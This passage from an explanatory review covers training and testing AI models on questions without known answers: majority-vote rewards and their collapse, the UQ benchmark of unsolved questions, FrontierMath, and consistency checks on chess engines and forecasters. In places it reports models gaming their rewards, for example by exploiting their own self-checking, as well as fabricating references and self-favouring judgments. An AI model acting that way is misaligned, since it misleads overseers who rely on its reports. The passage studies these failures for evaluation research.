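With a small set of problems, the model soon gives the same answer to each problem on every attempt. All the attempts then earn the same reward, so none is better than average and the model learns little more. He and colleagues also found that the model had changed about half as much after training on 32 problems as after training on 512. They suggest that it memorises answers to the small set without changing how it approaches other problems.

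*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of dataset size as a race between each problem's own favoured answer and an answer common to all problems. The problems share the model's parameters, and some parameter changes affect every answer at once, for example by making "0" more likely. With *N* problems, each gets only 1/*N* of the training, so the push towards its own favoured answer weakens as *N* grows. The pull towards a common answer doesn't weaken, because every problem contributes to it. With many problems, the model therefore stays undecided for longer, which gives the common answer more time to take over.

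Ding worked this out for problems with two possible answers and votes of three attempts. A problem counts as undecided while the model gives each answer a probability between 21% and 79%. In this range a small shared push gets stronger over time, and outside it the push fades. The number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly

*N* = 2.6 / (λ²*G*)

Here λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less sure of its answers. The 2.6 comes from simulations. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts out 62% sure of its answer to each problem, *G* is about 0.51 and the formula gives 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536. With more problems than that, the model's reward rose to nearly 1 while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance.

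A small neural network trained to compare sums of digits behaved similarly. It never collapsed when Ding designed it with no parameter that could push all its answers in the same direction, and the collapses returned when Ding added one. But the risk was higher than the theory implied. One network started out so confident that *G* was zero to three decimal places, which should have made it safe, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding has not tested the theory on pretrained language models, so it explains why a threshold might exist but not why He and colleagues found theirs between 128 and 512.

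Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers equally often. This stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

### How wrong votes can help

When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the votes were wrong, it became more certain of its wrong answers, as expected, but its scores on two sets of competition problems went up. This suggests that training does more than strengthen the model's existing answers, since that alone should have made the model worse.

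Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the combined effect of a batch of problems on the model. Each update adds together the changes from all the problems in the batch, often more than a hundred. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless the other wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

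Suppose each of 100 problems pushes the model one unit in the same useful direction and one unit in its own random direction. The useful pushes add up to 100 units, but the random ones mostly cancel and add up to about 10. A larger batch widens this gap, because the useful total grows in proportion to the number of problems and the random total grows only with its square root.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of training under various rewards with its direction under true answers. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite directions, although sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

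| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Match with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, about a fifth reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, about a fifth reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, nearly a third reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The last two rewards marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right. Because these errors followed a pattern, they added up instead of cancelling out, as errors also did in weak-to-strong training.

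Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with majority-vote rewards. At the start, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, none of which it was deliberately trained on. By the end, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. So training on some problems can correct the model's answers to others.

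Training on true answers was still better. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of successive steps pointed slightly in the same direction, so they may build up over a long run. They expect the method to fail where many answers rest on the same misconception.

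### Random rewards and memorised tests

Wrong votes may also help because some models improve with almost any reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards based on true answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

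Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that it is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test during its original training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word, or nearly so, from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

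Another explanation is clipping, a common rule that limits how much one update can change the model. Clipping may favour the model's existing habits, and Qwen models tend to solve maths problems by writing out code, which works well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains its own results, because its training data are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. It argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* also reports evidence that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that some non-Qwen models benefit too. It leaves the question open because the experiments used different models, prompts and settings.

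Some of what a model learns may come from the question itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. The results differed greatly depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. On this account, the instruction brings out a useful behaviour the model was already capable of, and even random rewards can reinforce it.

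This makes the largest gains from majority voting hard to interpret. Zuo and colleagues got many of theirs with Qwen models on MATH-500, and compared them mainly with the untrained model rather than one trained on random rewards. But random rewards can't easily explain all the results. Llama 3.1 8B also improved under majority voting, and Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes consistently pushed a model in the same direction as true answers, while random rewards did not. Majority votes probably contain information about which answers are right, but tests newer than the model would better show how much.

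### Checking answers instead of counting them

He et al. think that external rewards have better prospects. These rewards depend on something outside the model, such as the next words in a real document or the result of running a program or proof checker, rather than on the model's own confidence or agreement among its answers. Yang et al. similarly argue that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and reward hacking as it relies less on independent evidence.

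He and colleagues tested one such reward on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 33 from 2, 5 and 7 may take several tries, but checking that 7 × 5 − 2 = 33 takes one calculation. The model proposed solutions, then used a separate prompt to check each one against the rules, and the reward depended on the result of that check.

This worked much better than rewarding the model's confidence. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate because the model had started to exploit its own checking. They later recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model was less reliable and improved with only one of two checking prompts.

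The experiment is encouraging, but Countdown is a favourable case because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic, which a small model can do. The model also did the checking itself, so the reward was only partly independent of it, and He and colleagues say only that the rewards' accuracy was stable above 50% after the recovery. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside tools to majority voting, so that an answer that passes a check can beat a more popular wrong one. But neither approach helps with a question such as which research project to fund, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it.

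### Knowing when to stop

When He and colleagues trained a model on DAPO-17k, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers noticed the decline because they had true answers to compare with. A developer without true answers would have seen the model's answers agree more and more often, and could easily have taken this for progress and continued training.

Developers can detect some failures without an answer key. Anyone who read the outputs would notice a model that answers 0 to everything. In the runs of Shafayat and colleagues, the model also moved sharply away from its original version when its accuracy collapsed, which a developer could measure. But neither check would catch a model that had become certain of a different, plausible wrong answer to each question, because it would look the same as a model that had become certain of the right answers.

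He et al. propose using the time until collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. They say this prediction requires no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and measuring that accuracy requires knowing the correct answers.

A developer might be able to decide when to stop training on questions without known answers by testing the model on a few questions that have them. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and stopped training when accuracy on these was highest. Accuracy on three other tests peaked at almost the same step. All of these tests were competition maths, though, and a model might keep improving on questions that people can answer after it has started to get worse on the ones they can't.

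## Unsolved questions as a test: the UQ project

If a model can get better at questions people can answer while getting worse at those they can't, it makes sense to test it directly on questions people can't answer. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 questions that people had posted online and nobody had answered.

The UQ researchers were dissatisfied with the usual tests. Exam writers know the answers to their questions, and they have to make the questions artificially harder as models improve. Tests built from ordinary users' questions are more realistic, but most of those questions are easy. A question that many people have read and nobody has answered is probably hard, and a correct answer would be useful to the person who asked. But unsolved questions have no answer key for scoring the models.

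### From three million questions to 500

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites on subjects from mathematics to mythology. Nie and colleagues collected about three million unanswered questions from 80 of its sites and narrowed them down in three stages.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Unanswered questions | about 3,000,000 |
| After rules on age, views and votes | 33,916 |
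| After screening by language models | 7,685 |
| After human review | 500 |

The rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had many views and votes by their site's standards. They excluded questions with "why" in the title, which often invite opinions.

In the second stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged both the question and the attempt. A question survived if o4-mini rated it clear, answerable in principle and objective, and judged that GPT-4o had probably failed and that experts might fail too. The average estimated chance that GPT-4o was right fell from 51% to 14%. This average was bound to fall because the filter removed questions based on the same estimate, so the drop doesn't prove that the remaining questions are harder.

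People reviewed the remaining questions, although on the busiest sites they mostly chose those with the most votes. Of the final 500 questions, 349 come from three sites, two on mathematics and one on theoretical computer science. The rest are more varied. One person asks when the first overland road from Sweden to Finland was built, and several want to identify science-fiction stories they half remember.

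Some of these questions were unanswered only because nobody had looked hard enough. While preparing the test, the researchers solved one by identifying a 1971 comic about astronauts on a moon of Jupiter, and a Stack Exchange user solved another. Another question, from theoretical computer science, has become outdated because it assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the Lean-checked proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier have since refuted.

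### Three checks, three times each

Experts cannot read thousands of answers, so Nie and colleagues built validators, which use language models to screen the answers first. The main design has three stages:

1. **Relevance.** The model guesses the question from the answer alone, then compares its guess with the real question.
2. **Facts and logic.** The model looks for false claims, wrong calculations and faulty reasoning.
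3. **Correctness.** The model works out at least part of its own solution, then judges whether the answer is right and complete. Its instructions are to reject answers that are partial or only state that the problem is open.

The validator makes each judgement three times, and an answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favourable.

One proof by OpenAI's o3 failed at the second stage. It relied on the claim that any bounded continuous function can be approximated closely everywhere by functions that are zero outside a limited region. The validator gave the counterexample of a function that equals 1 everywhere, since any such approximation to it is off by 1 outside that region. An answer about the road to Finland reached the third stage, where the validator rejected it as too vague because it gave a plausible route but dated the road only to "by the 18th century".

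A validator is meant to reject bad answers. Passing it doesn't prove that an answer is right, so experts still have to check the answers that pass.

### Testing the validators on known answers

The researchers tested the validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, used as a stand-in for unsolved questions. Five models answered 100 questions each, and 65 of the 500 answers were right. The validators judged the answers without seeing the answer key.

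Precision is the share of passed answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that pass. Nie and colleagues report percentages, which readers can use to calculate the counts.

| Validator | Passed | Right among those passed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 445 | 59 | 13% | 91% | 21.6% |
| o3, three stages | 71 | 22 | 31% | 34% | 81.7% |
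| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must agree | 40 | 16 | 40% | 25% | 85.4% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 87.0% |

(The percentages for o3 alone fit 496 answers, 64 of them right.)

The plain prompt only asked Claude whether the answer was correct. Its precision was 13%, no better than picking answers at random, since 13% of all the answers were right. The answers that the best validator passed were three times as likely to be right, but most were still wrong, and it rejected 49 of the 65 right answers.

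The accuracy column makes this validator look much better than it is. Its 85.4% comes from passing 16 right answers and rejecting 411 wrong ones, but a validator that rejected every answer would score 87%. When nearly all the answers are wrong, accuracy mostly reflects how often a validator rejects answers.

The same problem affects one of the paper's arguments that checking is easier than answering. On these questions, o3 got about 20% right but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. Rejecting every answer would probably have been about 80% accurate. The rise in precision from 13% to 40% is better evidence that the validators can recognise some right answers.

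Making a validator stricter did not reliably improve its precision. When Nie and colleagues had o3 judge each answer's correctness three times and required three favourable verdicts, 55 answers passed, of which 16 were right (29%). When they required five favourable verdicts, 34 passed, of which 9 were right (26%). The extra verdicts came from the same model, and they removed a slightly larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

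Precision also depends on what share of the answers are right. The best validator passed about 25% of the right answers and 5.5% of the wrong ones. Suppose it did the same on 1,000 answers to much harder questions, with only 20 of those answers right. It would pass about 5 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so its precision would fall from 40% to about 8%. We therefore can't apply a precision measured on an exam to unsolved questions, where nobody knows what share of the answers are right.

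The researchers also tried the validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers and found a similar pattern. But that sample is small, and people had managed to answer these questions. The exam's answer key also isn't fully reliable. The audit described earlier found many faults in its physics questions, so some answers that the validators seem to have wrongly passed may have been right.

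### Favouring their own answers

With simple prompts, the validators overestimated how often models were right, and did so more for some models than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured its own answers. OpenAI's models overrated their own and each other's answers, while Claude overrated all models' answers. o3 was less biased than the weaker o3-mini, but still biased.

Shared mistakes may explain much of this bias, since a judge easily misses an error it would make itself. The three-stage o3 validator removed most of the bias on the exam.

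A poor validator may not even put models in the right order. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six validators, four of the five came first under at least one validator. The strongest validator ranked them correctly, but the researchers needed the answer key to know which one was strongest. They therefore decided that validators alone should not rank models on unsolved questions.

### Ten right answers

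Eight models then answered the 500 unsolved questions, and the researchers screened the 4,000 answers with the three-stage o3 validator. It passed 193 answers to 144 questions, or about 5% of all answers, compared with 14% on the exam. Experts or the people who had asked the questions checked answers to 91 of these questions and accepted an answer to 10: six in mathematics and one each in physics, programming, statistics and old computers.

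About 11% of the checked questions had a right answer. The share for all 144 could be between 7% and 44%, depending on how many of the 53 unchecked questions had one. The checked answers were also not a random sample, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right.

Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. One, about mathematical logic, cited a 1994 journal article that a reviewer could not find in the journal. The validator missed these fabricated references because it used a reasoning model rather than one designed to search the web. It also passed some answers that amounted to "nobody knows", despite instructions to reject them.

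The human verdicts weren't always clear-cut. The model o3-pro identified a half-remembered novel as *The Year of the Quiet Sun*, and the person who had asked later accepted a human's answer naming the same book. The reviewers still marked the model's answer incorrect because it had made up details such as the book's length. But they accepted a mathematical answer that left the main question open, because it explained how a well-known conjecture would settle part of it. The person who asked that question noted that much of the answer repeated points from earlier comments.

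Another possibility is that o3 still favoured answers from its own model family. It passed 44 of its own answers and 25 of Gemini's, but people accepted only 1 of the 25 o3 answers they checked and 3 of the 10 Gemini answers. These numbers are too small to show whether o3 was biased or just gave more answers that looked convincing, and the two are hard to tell apart without an answer key.

### Open problems in 2026

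These scores are now out of date. In June 2026, the leaderboard in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still showed only ten solved questions and no models from that year. The validator had passed 88 of GPT-5's answers, more than for any other model, but GPT-5 ranked sixth because none had passed human verification. The leaderboard didn't show how many of the 88 anyone had checked.

Models have become far better at open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls them superhuman at finding solutions and reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with internal Claude models. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

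A list of successes doesn't show how often a model fails unless readers also know how many problems it tried. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and reported results on 372, or roughly 9%. Epoch AI has built tests that set the list of problems in advance, so that outsiders can count the failures too.

One of these, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains problems whose solutions are mathematical objects that are hard to find but that a computer program can check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid of +1s and −1s, with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Finding one is very hard, but a computer can quickly check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic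 researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

Programs replace most of the expert's work in this test, but they also limit which problems it can include. A program can check an object that somebody has found, but not a claim that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, can't be solved in the required form. Failing on one of those isn't evidence that a model is weak. Epoch doesn't give models percentage scores, and it retires each problem once somebody solves it.

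People still have to make some difficult decisions. Epoch removed two problems because their checking programs might reject a correct solution. It also removed the first problem that AI had solved, a conjecture described in Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, after deciding the problem wasn't notable enough. A member of a team that solved another problem with AI's help said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch first credited the people, then introduced a separate label for such collaborations in September.

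Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a second test, which uses 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and accepts only proofs in Lean. Each model had one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. In the first results, from September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. Some failures may be due to the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. An 18-page proof of an earlier result on another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on.

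Neither of Epoch's tests could include the question about the road to Finland, because no program can check whether an answer to it is right. The same is true of most questions people ask, so somebody has to read what the model wrote.

### When answers arrive faster than experts can check them

A verified answer to an unsolved question is strong evidence of what a model can do. The model can't have memorised the answer from an answer key, although somebody may have published it elsewhere. If experts had worked seriously on the question and failed, the model has also done something they could not.

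Ten such answers reveal much less about how often the model is right. People checked only answers that had passed the validator, so they never saw the right answers it rejected. On the exam, o3's validator passed only about a third of the right answers. If it did the same on the unsolved questions, it could have rejected around 20 right answers. Experts could estimate the number by checking a random sample of rejected answers, but they would spend most of their time on wrong ones.

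Checking is so slow that anyone who waits for experts before deciding whether to release or rely on a model may get their verdict after the developer has replaced it. By September 2025, people had checked 106 of the 4,000 answers in the UQ experiment, less than 3%. A year later, OpenAI released 722 papers in one day.

The validator passes too many wrong answers to make the decision instead, or for its verdicts to serve as a reward in training. On the exam, 49 of the 71 answers that o3's validator passed were wrong, so about 69% of the rewards would have gone to wrong answers. The models that gave those answers had not been trained to get past the validator. A model trained on its verdicts could learn to invent references, since these often go undetected.

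An overseer can estimate how often a model is right by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of its answers. With a sample of 100, the estimate will usually be within 10 percentage points of the true rate, whether the model has produced a thousand answers or a million. But most of the mistakes will fall outside the sample. If 5% of 10,000 answers are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about five of the 500 mistakes, and people may act on the other 495.

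Sampling also requires experts who can judge every answer in the sample. If they skip the ones they can't judge, as is likely with unsolved questions, the estimate covers only the answers that people can check. The skipped answers may include the model's best work and its most convincing mistakes.

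## Consistency checks in chess, forecasting and law

An expert who can't judge either of two answers may still see that they contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the next World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. The team can't win without getting through the group stage, so the second probability has to be at least as high as the first. At least one of the forecasts is therefore wrong, even though nobody knows yet how the team will do.

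*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general test. The tester picks questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relationship, then looks for cases where the model's answers violate it. The tester doesn't need to know the true answers. The test uses contradictions to find mistakes, rather than to choose training labels as Internal Coherence Maximization does.

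### Chess positions with equal value

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any person. Its results show that it is strong overall, but people can't tell whether it has judged a particular position correctly. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues compared its ratings of positions that any amateur can see are equivalent:

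- **Turned boards.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Mirrored positions.** White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that Leela considers best should barely change Leela's own rating.

The turned boards were random positions with eight pieces, and the rest came from master-level games.

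| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned boards | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Serious failures were rare, but some were very large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could play for checkmate.

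Searching eight times as many positions reduced Leela's failures on recommended moves only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also failed all four checks.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selection and small changes:

1. Generate 1,000 random boards and measure how much Leela's rating changes when each is turned by 180 degrees.
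2. Select boards with large changes.
3. Exchange pieces between pairs of these boards, then alter each board slightly, for example by moving one piece.
4. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new boards.

About 0.01% of 50,000 random boards had ratings that differed by more than 0.75. In three runs of the algorithm, the share was between 0.08% and 0.2%. Like the programs that learned to beat superhuman Go engines, the algorithm needed only the engine's outputs.

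### Forecasts, human rights cases and bail

Fluri and colleagues then tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about the future. They asked each question several times and used the median answer.

| Check | Example | GPT-3.5-turbo failures | GPT-4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will more than half of US senators be women in 2035? Will half or fewer? | 52.6% | 10.9% |
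| Paraphrase | The same question in four wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order in time | What will the men's 100-metre record be in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040? | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The chances of A, of B, of A if B happens, and of B if A happens | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The table includes only large failures. For negation, a failure meant that the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The standard was stricter for Bayes' rule, which partly explains the high rates in the last row. Under this rule, the chance of B times the chance of A if B happens should equal the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens, because both products give the chance that A and B both happen. The researchers counted a failure if the two products differed by more than 4 percentage points.

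Randomness in the models' answers explains only a small part of the failures. When the researchers repeated a question word for word instead of rephrasing it, GPT-3.5-turbo's failure rate on the paraphrase check fell from about 30% to 6%.

In law, the truth can be missing because nobody finds out whether a suspect kept in jail would have committed another crime if released. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten variants of each, five with a more serious record and five with a less serious one. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), a worse record led to a more favourable answer. Most of these involved a change to or from "undecided", and only 10 were reversals between yes and no.

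Another test used a smaller model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. Finding that fact required access to the model's internal activity, which an outside tester may not have.

### A sure profit from two forecasts

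Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, and will buy or sell $1 contracts at those prices. A trader can sell the forecaster a contract on each outcome, for 60 cents and 50 cents, and collect $1.10. Exactly one contract will pay out $1, so the trader makes a profit of 10 cents whatever happens, which is called arbitrage. Since the true probabilities add up to 100%, at least one of the forecasts must be off by 5 percentage points or more.

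Suppose another forecaster predicts rain every day in a desert town where it never rains. The forecaster gives 100% to rain tomorrow, 0% to no rain, and 100% to rain on both of the next two days, and these answers stay the same however someone words the questions. The forecasts are perfectly consistent with each other but always wrong. A trader who knew the local weather would win every bet against the forecaster, but comparing the forecasts with each other would never reveal the problem.

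*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used arbitrage to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. Simply counting percentage points would rate forecasts of 60% and 50% for an event and its negation as no worse than forecasts of 89% and 1%, since both pairs add up to 10 points away from 100%. But the second pair seems worse, because 89% implies an 11% chance of the negation, 11 times the stated 1%.

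In their metric, the forecaster's prices move as the trader bets, so the trader can't keep trading at the original price. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the score is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This gives about 0.01 for 60% and 50%, and about 0.06 for 89% and 1%. In the first case, the trader guarantees the largest profit by moving the prices to about 55% and 45%. These new prices are consistent, so the calculation also produces a corrected forecast.

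### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, each comparing answers to related questions. One covers conditional forecasts. If a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a bill a 40% chance of passing if that party wins, it should give a 20% chance of both happening.

The researchers tested language models from 2024 on events that happened after the models' training data ended. They compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

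A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that inconsistency tracks inaccuracy perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated. The last row uses errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, instead of inconsistency.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
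| MMLU errors | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks were only slightly better than the exam at identifying good forecasters. A second metric, which measures how far a contradiction exceeds what random sampling would produce, did better (0.85 and 0.66). Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation probably exists because more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The conditional check looks more useful because it did well on both sets of questions and under both metrics. However, the researchers tested only a few models.

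If consistency correlates with accuracy, making a model more consistent might make it more accurate. The researchers tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model several related questions and replaces its answer with one corrected for consistency. If a model gives 60% to a question and 50% to its negation, its answer to the question becomes about 55%. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced contradictions on the checks used to correct the forecasts, but it didn't reliably reduce them on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

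### Waiting for the answer

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, unlike the results of most tasks without an answer key. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have seen the answers in training. Half of the questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

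Forecasting models are compared with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), compared with 0.101 for the best model in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

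But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked mostly alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges the problem with old forecasts.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives them the current price on market questions, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price after allowing for the number of tests. Copying a good price produces accurate forecasts, but it doesn't help with questions that have no market.

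The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions. The AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, where a negative score means it did worse than the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, far too small a difference to tell which team was better. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

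De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament, in August. So the best AI systems are now about as accurate as expert forecasters on questions whose answers become known within a few months.

Consistency checks give a result immediately, while ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking only after 50 days and the spring tournament took more than three months.

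### Why tests on past events leak answers

Instead of waiting for outcomes, a developer can test a model on events that have already happened, which forecasters call backtesting. But the model may already know the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, describes several ways this can happen. For example, training data may include later events than the developer thinks, and a search engine may return an article written after the event because it has the wrong date for it. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. The review cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome.

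Even a small leak of answers can matter when two forecasters' scores are close. The review gives the example of the system AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). A system exactly as good as the superforecasters could also score 0.108 if it knew the answers to about 3% of the questions. AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. We can't infer from this how many questions were affected, because a forecast can draw on many search results, but the leaks are enough to make such a narrow lead uncertain.

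Paleka and colleagues avoided the most obvious leak by using only events that happened after the models were trained. This leaves only a few months of questions for a new model, and a model with search access would need further precautions.

### Forecasts that never get a score

Waiting to score a forecast about 2060 isn't practical, because by then people will have acted on it and the model will be long out of date. Researchers can instead score the same forecaster on nearer events. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well.

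Accuracy on those questions may not carry over to the long-term ones, and it doesn't always carry over between subjects. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder) reports that an Anthropic researcher used internal Claude models to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

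Some forecasts can never be scored. Suppose a city asks a model how a new tax would affect unemployment. The city can observe unemployment with the tax or without it, but not both, so it never sees the difference. Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If engineers reinforce a dam because a model predicted that it would fail, they won't learn whether it would have failed without the work.

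Alexander adds that a correct conditional forecast may not answer the question people care about. If a recession makes people vote out the government, a poor economy will tend to follow an opposition victory, even if the new government's policies do no harm. Someone could misread a model's correct forecast of a poor economy under the opposition as a reason not to vote for the opposition.

The Forecasting Research Institute is studying such questions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can measure the effect of a decision directly by loading a saved game, changing that decision and playing on, as many times as they like. The game is a stand-in, so what works in it may not work for real economies.

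Consistency checks can be applied to forecasts that nobody can score. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a city will introduce a tax, a 50% chance that unemployment will rise if it does, and a 20% chance that unemployment will rise if it doesn't. The overall chance of a rise must then be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%. If the model answers 30% when asked directly, at least one of its four forecasts is wrong, and we know this before the city decides. An answer of 38% would make the forecasts consistent, but all four could still be badly wrong.

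### Passing, failing and training on the checks

If a check is valid, failing it shows that the model made a mistake, but not which answer is wrong. The chess checks on forced moves and turned boards follow from the rules of the game. Checks that reword a question are less reliable. One of Fluri and colleagues' paraphrases changed "at least 100 deaths" to "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties usually include the wounded, so a model could reasonably give the second version a higher probability.

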